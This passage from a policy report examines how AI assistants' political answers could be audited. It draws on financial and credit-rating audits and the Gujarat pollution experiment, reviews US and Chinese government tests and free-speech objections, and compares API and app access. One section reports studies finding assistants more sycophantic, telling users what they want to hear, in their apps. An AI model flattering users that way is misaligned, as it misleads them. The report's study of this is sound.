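Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed the conflict of interest in several ways. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems, to companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of directors who are independent of management must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The Act also created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms and punish misconduct, ending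 a long period in which the profession largely supervised itself.

The company still pays its auditor, though, and can keep the same audit firm for decades if the firm changes the partner in charge. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not require it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that the Act reduced some conflicts of interest between consulting and auditing but left auditors dependent on their clients, and that inspectors have repeatedly found auditors treating required steps as a formality.

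It is hard to measure how much the Act improved audits, because nobody inspected them in the same way before it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) attributes substantial improvement in audits over two decades to the pressure of public inspection reports. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB's report on Deloitte (2026) explains that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

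*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. The first four in the table, known as the "Big Four", audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
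| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Audits of brokerage firms did far worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB picks most audits for inspection because they look risky, so none of these rates applies to all audits.

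### Can the inspectors be trusted?

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog questions that explanation. It gives odds of 1 in 14,000 that chance produced the Big Four's improvement, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, about twice the rate inspectors reported. The post suggests that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC above it, removed findings staff had proposed, but says this is speculation because the law keeps the process confidential.

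Low rates are not new, however. Thomson Reuters gives the Big Four's rate for 2020 as 12%, although a fall of 12 points in one year is unusual. An outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. The same problem would arise with a supervisor of AI auditors, which Brundage and colleagues propose modeling on the PCAOB, but that supervisor could publish the answers and scores it had rechecked.

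In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have closed the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one member of the board, and the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million, the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42%, CFO Dive reports.

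The new board is changing how the PCAOB works. Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control and says the current method draws conclusions from a "non-statistical sample of audits", according to CFO Brew. That criticism is fair, but a system that looks good on paper can still produce bad audits. The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

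In August 2026, the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' interests within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). But in November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). The PCAOB still inspects and punishes auditors, but one agency was able to replace most of its leadership and shrink its budget within about a year.

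### Credit rating agencies

Agencies such as Moody's and S&P judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A credit rating is a published opinion on a scale, so it resembles an audit of slant more closely than an audit of accounts does. Investors used to pay for ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began to charge the borrowers whose debt they rated. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings with people who hadn't paid for them. An auditor who publishes every answer and score would have the same trouble selling them to readers.

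Before 2008, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities that needed high ratings to sell. A bank could show the same package to several rating agencies and pay only the one whose rating it used. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. One cause was this conflict of interest, and another was that the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

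Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that payment did matter. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than colleagues who dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other found that an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

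Investors who lost money had difficulty suing the rating agencies. US courts have generally treated published ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, so an investor often had to prove that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored the truth. But in 2009, a federal judge in New York refused to apply this protection to ratings that agencies had given only to a small group of investors.

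Similar protection would help an independent auditor of AI assistants if a company or a government tried to punish it for an unwelcome finding. It would also shield a careless auditor, and a voter misled by a sloppy score would probably have no remedy. A partial fix comes from finance. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that they earned something even if the issuer disliked the rating. An AI company that commissions an audit could likewise pay in advance and give up any right to stop publication.

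### Other ways to pay

A financial auditor needs the company's permission to see its records. Anyone can question an AI assistant, so an audit of default answers needs no contract with the AI company unless the auditor wants internal information. The funding could therefore come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources, including insurers and industry levies, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work. Insurers pay for accuracy in other fields because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. They are unlikely to pay for these audits because political slant causes no loss that anyone insures against.

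A levy on AI companies would be the steadiest source of funding. A levy already funds the PCAOB, bringing in $306 million in 2026, most of it from listed companies, according to Thomson Reuters. That money pays only for supervising auditors, and each company still pays its own auditor. For AI assistants, a levy could fund the audits themselves. The upper estimate for auditing six assistants at the lowest level is $3.6 million, or about a third of a cent for each of ChatGPT's weekly users.

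The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, objects that the PCAOB's fee "functions as a tax" (King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Defenders can reply that the public benefit justifies a small tax on the companies that make the oversight necessary. Whoever sets the fee can underfund the work, and the SEC cut this fee by 18% in a single year. A law on AI audits could exempt small developers from a similar fee and fix its formula for several years, though a later legislature could repeal the law.

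Having a regulator assign auditors has the best evidence behind it. In Gujarat, India, polluting factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. The rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their licence. Even so, Duflo and colleagues found that the average fee was too low to cover the required measurements at most plants, so auditors were probably skipping some of them.

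In an experiment run with the regulator's help, about half of 473 plants were randomly moved to a new audit system. Each of these plants was randomly assigned an auditor, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. A separate agency made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if these checks showed that their reports were accurate.

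Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant below the pollution limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind, and the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants they got by lottery than at plants that hired them. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution. Because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, they could not say how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the research.

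If AI audits copied the Gujarat scheme, an official who assigns auditors of political answers could send a hostile one to a disfavoured company. A public lottery would prevent that, but people would then fight over which auditors are eligible, and a lottery among only three would be almost meaningless. Political slant is also harder to recheck than smoke, because two honest teams may score the same answer differently. A second team can still confirm that the assistant gave the recorded answers and that the dates in them are correct.

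Public grants suit universities, which could compete for them without asking any AI company for money. The sums need not be large by government standards. The UK AI Security Institute reports £66 million in annual funding, as Brundage and colleagues note. But grants usually last only a few years, and a government can cancel research it dislikes. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation ended many grants for work on misinformation. Scientists rather than ministers could choose the projects, and funders in several countries could share the cost, so that no single cancellation would stop the monitoring, though individual research teams could still lose their funding.

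Philanthropy can fund audits soonest because it needs no new law. But donors may have political aims or own shares in an AI company, and they may lose interest after a few years, when a series of monthly measurements is becoming useful. Disclosure and a cap on the proportion of funding from each donor would help limit their influence. Money from both conservative and progressive foundations would also make the results easier to believe. Because donors may still leave, philanthropy seems best for the first few years of an audit programme, followed by a levy or long public grants. Whoever pays, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that the audited company should not choose the auditor and that someone else should recheck part of the work.

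### Where the comparison fails

Financial auditors apply detailed rules that companies, investors and courts accept, and they can usually check a company's accounts against outside facts. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, €1.9 billion that it had reported as cash turned out not to exist, and the banks that supposedly held the money could confirm that they didn't have it. There is no similar outside record for checking whether an answer about abortion is balanced, and people disagree about what neutrality requires.

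Auditing accounts and auditing AI answers differ in degree, since accounting also involves judgment. Reasonable accountants disagree over what a brand or a doubtful loan is worth, and Enron used agreed rules to make misleading accounts look acceptable. But nearly all investors want to know what the company is worth, so the "reasonable investor" is a workable test of materiality. A reasonable Democrat and a reasonable Republican may want opposite things from an answer about a Senate race, and may have different views on how much slant is too much.

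Auditors of default answers could give a formal opinion on some claims but only a measurement on others. They can check an answer about polling hours against the official record, and a company's description of its system prompt against the prompt itself, if the company grants access. For slant, they can report who judged the answers, on what scale and with what margin of error. An auditor who called the result "fair", as auditors of accounts do, would be claiming an agreement about fairness that does not exist.

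## Governments as auditors and the risk of political pressure

Some governments already judge how AI models answer political questions, even though people disagree about what a fair answer is. They do so when they buy models, enforce consumer law, test foreign products or, in China, decide which assistants may launch. A government can cancel a contract, open an investigation or block a release, so companies have reason to please it whether or not its judgment is sound.

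### Buying "unbiased" models

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of model behind AI assistants) that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

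The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. An agency must obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's properties, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that breach the principles. If it needs more, it can ask about training, system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests. It should not demand the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A vendor that breaches the principles can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

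Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor. The guidance contains no question set or pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model from the same documents. The rules cover only what agencies buy, but a company that sells the same model to the public may find it cheaper to adjust it once for both.

The order is explicit about which slant worries the president. It names critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, among other ideas, but no right-wing dogma. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, quote this list in a joint comment to the FTC. They accept that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, because a government can generally decide what speech it adopts, but they object to applying the same preferences to products everybody else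 uses.

### Slant as consumer deception

An executive order in December 2025 told the FTC to explain how federal consumer law bears on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued on July 1, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's decisions.

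The FTC's argument starts from advertising. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, explains that the FTC thinks AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", the best output that technology reasonably allows, so consumers expect accuracy unless told otherwise. As evidence of their trust, the FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept a system's output without further checking more than 90% of the time. By this reasoning, a company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal without disclosing it is likely to be deceiving its customers.

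The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices". The company's motive makes no difference, whether it is pursuing its own politics, giving in to public pressure or obeying a state law. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make companies liable for discriminatory results, and argues that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may therefore be at risk.

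The proposal generally doesn't cover hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical weaknesses. A company can also protect itself with a disclosure that is prominent enough to change what users expect and isn't placed in the terms of service, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

The FTC relies on these limits when it claims that it would police undisclosed steering and not opinions. On this view, a company could sell a socialist assistant or a libertarian one as long as its customers knew what they were getting. Sayyed (2026) calls the exclusion of hallucinations sensible and the disclosure defence an important concession, but thinks the idea of an implied promise departs from the FTC's long-standing policy on deception. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression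 of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, agrees that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue, because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical information.

An audit that found a slant would not be enough to win such a case, because the slant might come from training text that nobody chose for its politics. The FTC would also need evidence of a deliberate choice, such as training instructions or a system prompt, and evidence that customers expected something else. It has little evidence so far of what customers expected. The joint comment notes that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data. The comment's footnotes also show that companies make different promises. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

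Comments closed on July 31, and there is no sign yet of a final version. According to Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the FTC released a related statement in August on disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the intent. Even a final statement on accuracy would not bind anyone directly. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, and calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one. The FTC would have to bring a case and persuade a court to punish a company, but a cautious company might retrain its model long before that.

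### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had tried a similar theory a year earlier with much weaker evidence. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank them. In July 2025, Bailey still wrote to Microsoft, along with Google, Meta and OpenAI. He suggested that such answers might break Missouri's law against deceptive business practices and demanded internal records about how the companies select or suppress information.

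A single question can't show that an assistant is slanted, and this one has no correct answer to check against. An auditor would have repeated the question, varied the wording, and asked for rankings on subjects where a different president might rank low. Bailey's inquiry also shows that a state can put pressure on a company just by demanding internal records, even if it never reaches a finding. Answering the demand takes lawyers and time, and the easiest way to avoid another is to stop the assistant from ranking presidents.

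### Tests of foreign models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, has done more careful work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English.

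CAISI's evaluation comes closer to an audit than the other American efforts described so far. It asked a fixed set of questions, compared the results with a reference group and tested in more than one language. Without the multilingual testing, it would have missed most of the censorship in Kimi. But it tested downloadable models rather than the companies' own apps, so its findings don't describe everything a user of DeepSeek's app would see.

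The questions are also one-sided. A test for Chinese government narratives cannot detect an American model repeating the US government's, so the American models' better scores don't show that they are neutral in general. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The findings may well be right, given what Chinese law requires, but readers in other countries would have more reason to trust them if the publisher weren't also promoting the competing products.

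### China's approval before release

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 explained how to test a model, and a similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that could undermine the socialist system or national unity, and requires each company to keep three question banks.

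| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample for a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A company can run these tests itself or hire someone else to run them. Officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also ask models their own questions before approving them.

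None of the American routes has thresholds this precise. The third bank is a clever feature because without it a company could pass by refusing everything that touches on politics. An independent auditor could also score unnecessary refusals as well as bad answers. But the second bank requires the model to refuse questions on subjects the Party doesn't want discussed, and an "acceptable" answer is one that the state accepts. A model that concealed an official's wrongdoing could therefore get full marks, even if the questions were carefully sampled.

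### The free speech objections

American critics of the FTC's proposal argue that the First Amendment bars the US government from taking this approach. They say that designing a model involves editorial choices. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's model spec, which tells ChatGPT which sources to rely on and which content to avoid. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated similar choices by social media platforms as protected expression. It wrote that it is not the government's role to decide "what counts as the right balance" when private parties speak. *Moody* concerned the selection of other people's posts, so courts would have to extend it to cover text that an AI assistant writes.

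The ACLU doesn't think everything an AI system does is speech. If a company uses a model to reject job applicants, the state may regulate the rejection as conduct, and New York City already requires audits of hiring tools. A default answer about abortion is much closer to an editorial than to a hiring decision.

A second criticism concerns the FTC's powers. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, argue that the FTC may police commercial speech, such as advertisements, but not the content of media. In 2004, the FTC's chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because nobody could judge the slogan without judging the news. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* made an even bolder promise, offering readers accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias "of any kind",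 and the FTC has never enforced a promise like that.

The FTC can reply that it would be judging the advertisement, not the answer. It did so in 1967, when it ruled against the publisher Rodale Press, which had advertised that readers of a health encyclopedia would find the answer to any health problem. Szóka and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions for health claims that evidence can disprove. The FTC would have to define objectivity before it could decide whether an assistant is as objective as its maker says.

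The deepest disagreement is about whether there is an unsteered answer from which a company could depart. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say there isn't, because a model becomes useful only through post-training, which always involves human judgments. Training a model to set out both sides of the abortion debate steers it, as does training it to take a side. If all models are steered, the FTC has to choose which steering to pursue. Its proposal warns against "so-called 'equity'" and against correcting historical injustices, which suggests how it would choose. The three groups add that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines.

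Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, a media reform group, call this viewpoint discrimination, the form of censorship that US courts tolerate least. They also argue that vague terms such as "ideological" would let officials pick their targets. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* treats the legal analysis, which applies the ban on deception to companies' statements about their models, as less worrying than the rhetoric around it, which reads like a plan to sue over liberal answers. The free speech argument also has support outside the left. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Public Comment re* uses it against Colorado's law, on the grounds that the state would be forcing developers to train their models in a particular way.

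The critics don't accept that disclosure solves the problem. US law lets the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A notice saying that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither, and the ACLU points out that courts have repeatedly struck down laws that made platforms explain their views on contested subjects. The joint comment is more favorable to requiring companies to publish their system prompts, because that text already exists and publishing it doesn't commit anyone to a belief. In a 2026 study it cites, 89% of participants supported some degree of openness about system prompts.

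The FTC's case would be strongest against a specific false statement. Suppose a company advertised that it gave its assistant no instructions about candidates, but its system prompt included an instruction to praise one of them. The FTC could prove the deception by comparing the two texts, without assessing any answers. Most of the critics would probably not object, since they support the FTC's past action against a company that claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The case is much weaker where the supposed promise is as general as giving the "best output".

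### Which objections apply to an audit that only publishes

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a university or newspaper is free to publish a poor score. It is less clear whether the amendment restricts a public body whose only power is to publish scores. The Dutch data protection authority acted much like such a body when it published a test of chatbots' voting advice in 2025.

| Objection to the FTC's proposal | Private auditor that publishes | State auditor that only publishes |
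|---|---|---|
| No neutral answer exists to compare with | Applies to slant, but not to facts such as polling dates | Applies in the same way |
| Government may not correct the balance of opinion | Does not apply | Applies if publication works as a threat |
| The rule is too vague to follow | No legal force, but vague criteria make a score useless | Same, and worse if companies fear what comes next |
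| Companies may not be forced to state beliefs | Does not apply to questions asked from outside | Applies if the state demands explanations |
| Nobody has shown what consumers expect | Applies only if the auditor says users were misled | Applies in the same way |

The objection about neutral answers weakens a professor's audit as much as one by the FTC, because it is about what an auditor can know, not what the law allows. An auditor can address it by reporting how people rated the answers without judging whether the answers are fair.

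Whether publication works as a threat depends on what else the government can do. Jindia and colleagues cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision which held that officials may criticise ideas but may not use their powers to coerce private parties into suppressing them. An older case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), is an even closer match. A Rhode Island commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, and police officers visited afterwards to ask what the distributors had done about them. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

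A federal office that published monthly slant scores could end up in the same position. Its reports might be accurate and carefully worded, but every AI company would know that the same government awards contracts under the "woke AI" order and can open investigations through the FTC. Outside testers face this pressure too. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC opened a formal investigation in autumn 2026 that covered METR along with OpenAI and Anthropic. That inquiry reportedly concerns security incidents involving AI agents, not political answers, but non-profits that test models have probably noticed that the FTC can investigate them as well.

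### Safeguards for a state auditor

A government that wants to audit default answers could start by separating the auditor from ministers. Germany has done this in public broadcasting, for example, where the Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on the bodies that supervise the broadcaster ZDF. In 2017, Britain's statistics office stopped giving ministers early access to its figures, and an audit office could likewise release its scores to everyone at once.

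But legal protections for an agency's independence can fail. Congress designed the FTC as a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms, but President Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and the commission voted 2–0 to publish the AI proposal. This is another reason to fund audits outside the government as well.

The auditor should also publish its criteria, including the questions, the scale and the way it chooses raters, before it collects any answers. A published rule that every question about one party needs a counterpart about the other would have ruled out Missouri's test. Applied to countries, the same rule would have made CAISI look for American official narratives in American models.

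The most important safeguard is to give the auditor no power to order particular answers. It could report that an assistant gave the wrong registration deadline in 6% of its replies, and publish the correct date, but it could not dictate what the assistant says about immigration or fine a company over those answers. A government could easily get around this restriction if other agencies were free to act on the findings. Nobody can stop a procurement officer from reading a public report, so the law would have to say that a score for political slant alone can never justify a penalty, an investigation or the loss of a contract.

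A company's own factual claims could be an exception. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think tests of AI models are still too unreliable for a law to require everyone to report the results, but could already help support claims that companies choose to make. If a company advertises that its assistant gets voting deadlines right 99% of the time, a consumer authority could use the auditor's results to check that number.

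## Getting access to what users see

An auditor, public or private, needs the answers that an assistant gives to users. The API is the easiest way to collect answers, but it skips much of the product that people use. Other routes come closer to what users see, but they take longer and may break the company's rules or need its cooperation.

### The levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
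|---|---|---|
| API | How a named model answers thousands of questions under known settings | Whether people who use the app get the same answers |
| Interface, by hand | What a new user saw on a certain date, including refusals and displayed sources | Rare errors and small slants, because the samples are small |
| Interface, by automated accounts | How often an answer occurs, and how it varies by language, place and date | What the assistant tells people with a long history of use |
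| Real users' accounts, with consent | How memory and personal details change answers | What people who would never volunteer receive |
| System prompts and change records | Which instruction, filter or setting changed, and when | What effect the change had, unless someone also asks questions |
| Company logs of real conversations | What people ask, and how many of them received a certain kind of answer | What the same people would have seen under other settings |
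| The model's internals and training records | Whether staff trained the model towards a slant on purpose | What reaches users after prompts, filters and web search |

Outsiders can use the API, the interface and volunteers' accounts without asking the company, although its terms may forbid some methods. Prompts, logs and training records stay with the company unless it agrees to share them or the law requires it to.

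Safety researchers usually rank access by how much of the model's inner workings an evaluator can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels. With "black-box" access, the evaluator can only ask questions and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds system prompts and some internal data, and "white-box" access covers everything, including the training data. (Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels instead describe how much confidence an audit justifies.) The API and the consumer app both count as black-box access on this scale, even though the difference between them is the one that matters most for default answers.

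### How far API answers differ from app answers

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) describe what they believe is the first large controlled comparison of answers from APIs and web interfaces. They put identical questions to seven systems (two ChatGPT, three Claude and two Gemini), running every question five times through each route. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are standard question sets with fixed scoring rules. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, obscure facts and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

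The team used strict controls. All requests came from one network, and all accounts for a given product had the same subscription. The team switched off memory, opened a new chat for every question and disabled web search. Gemini has no switch for web search, so they told it not to search. They sent the API and interface versions of a question within seconds of each other, in case the company updated the model in between. Then they stripped the formatting from both answers and scored them the same way.

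On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6 points. API answers were also more consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the interface. All seven systems were less accurate in the interface, but the gap varied widely. On the sycophancy test, where a higher score means less sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the interface. On the social bias test, one of the ChatGPT systems did slightly better in the interface.

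The most obvious possible explanation is the system prompt, which the interface adds and the API leaves out. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to the API questions for five of the systems. This made the API answers about as inconsistent as those from the interface, but hardly changed the gap in accuracy, which went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are higher than 3.4 because they count gaps in either direction as positive instead of letting them cancel out. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning did not reliably close the gap either. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies may run different versions of a model behind the API and the app, which outsiders cannot check.

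Wang and colleagues did not test political slant, so their 3.4 points can't be used to estimate how far an API audit would misjudge it. They also used paid accounts, including ChatGPT Enterprise, while most people have the free version. The sycophancy result is the most suggestive for politics, since an assistant that agrees more readily in the app might also agree more readily with a user's party. But that test uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with political questions.

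In a smaller study on a more political question, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about migration and "genetic interests" from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web. The web ratings were thirteen zeros, a 40 and a 42, which the researchers interpret as a malfunction rather than a considered rejection. Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim higher on the web (about 36) than through the API (15). In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 web attempts but answered 25 every time through the API.

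Scarso and colleagues tested only one such claim, and they set the API's randomness to zero, which web users cannot do. This setting probably explains some of the difference in consistency but is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points.

Research on other subjects also finds that the differences between app and API vary in direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in ChatGPT than through the API. With GPT-5, the differences were smaller, and the app behaved worse overall. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compared seven models on personality tests and found the API versions less hostile, although one might expect the apps to have stricter safeguards. An auditor therefore can't collect answers through the API and apply a standard correction. The API is still useful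 for trying out question wordings cheaply and for comparing models under fixed settings, as long as the auditor reports the result as a finding about the model.

### Asking through the interface

Testing by hand requires no special software and little money. Scarso and colleagues used two accounts for each model, in different browsers, started a new chat for every attempt and kept screenshots. An auditor can find some serious faults this way in an afternoon. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues typed 100 questions about the 2024 European and American elections into the web versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, in five languages. Gemini answered only 2% of them, while ChatGPT blocked very few and made some factual errors.

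To test Microsoft's Copilot, the same team built software that asked it 100 questions twice in each of ten languages. Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English but 23% in Greek. For the American election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. An auditor who tested only in English would have concluded that Microsoft blocked nearly all election questions.

An auditor can also find out whether an assistant serves some groups worse than others just by asking it questions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with the same requests in several English dialects. Rufus gave worse answers to requests in minority dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. An auditor could test answers about voter registration in the same way, without the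 company's help.

Automated accounts can also imitate people in different places. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied four search engines and two chatbots in the last week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used bots, automated browsers that typed and scrolled at a human pace. Each bot connected through a proxy, a relay that gave it a home internet address in one of five European countries or 15 American counties. The bots asked neutral questions, such as whom to vote for or which issues mattered most, and the team counted the parties and issues in the results.

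In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of press coverage. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. ChatGPT also mentioned the European radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, though not more than the press did. Because Damião and colleagues did not assess tone, an article attacking a party counted as much as one praising it.

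The audit provides much better evidence about search engines than about assistants. It covered 4,358 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers, spread over two elections and several languages. In the American part, bots questioned Copilot through its website, while ChatGPT's answers came through the API. Any difference between the two could come from how they were accessed as easily as from the products. Damião and colleagues note that refusal rates depended partly on whether they used the API.

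Collecting enough answers through an interface takes time. Asking 600 questions 20 times each, for example, takes 12,000 queries, though the right number of repeats depends on how much the answers vary. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid the companies' bot detection, and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that rate, without pauses, one account would need 240 hours, or ten days. Ten accounts could finish in a day if the limit applies to each account separately. A person spending two minutes on each query would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to cover one assistant.

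The company may also update its assistant during those ten days. The auditor should ask all 600 questions once, which takes 12 hours, before starting the second round. An update would then appear as a change in the answers from one round to the next. If the auditor instead asked each question 20 times before moving to the next, an update halfway through could look like a difference between topics.

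### Borrowing real users' accounts

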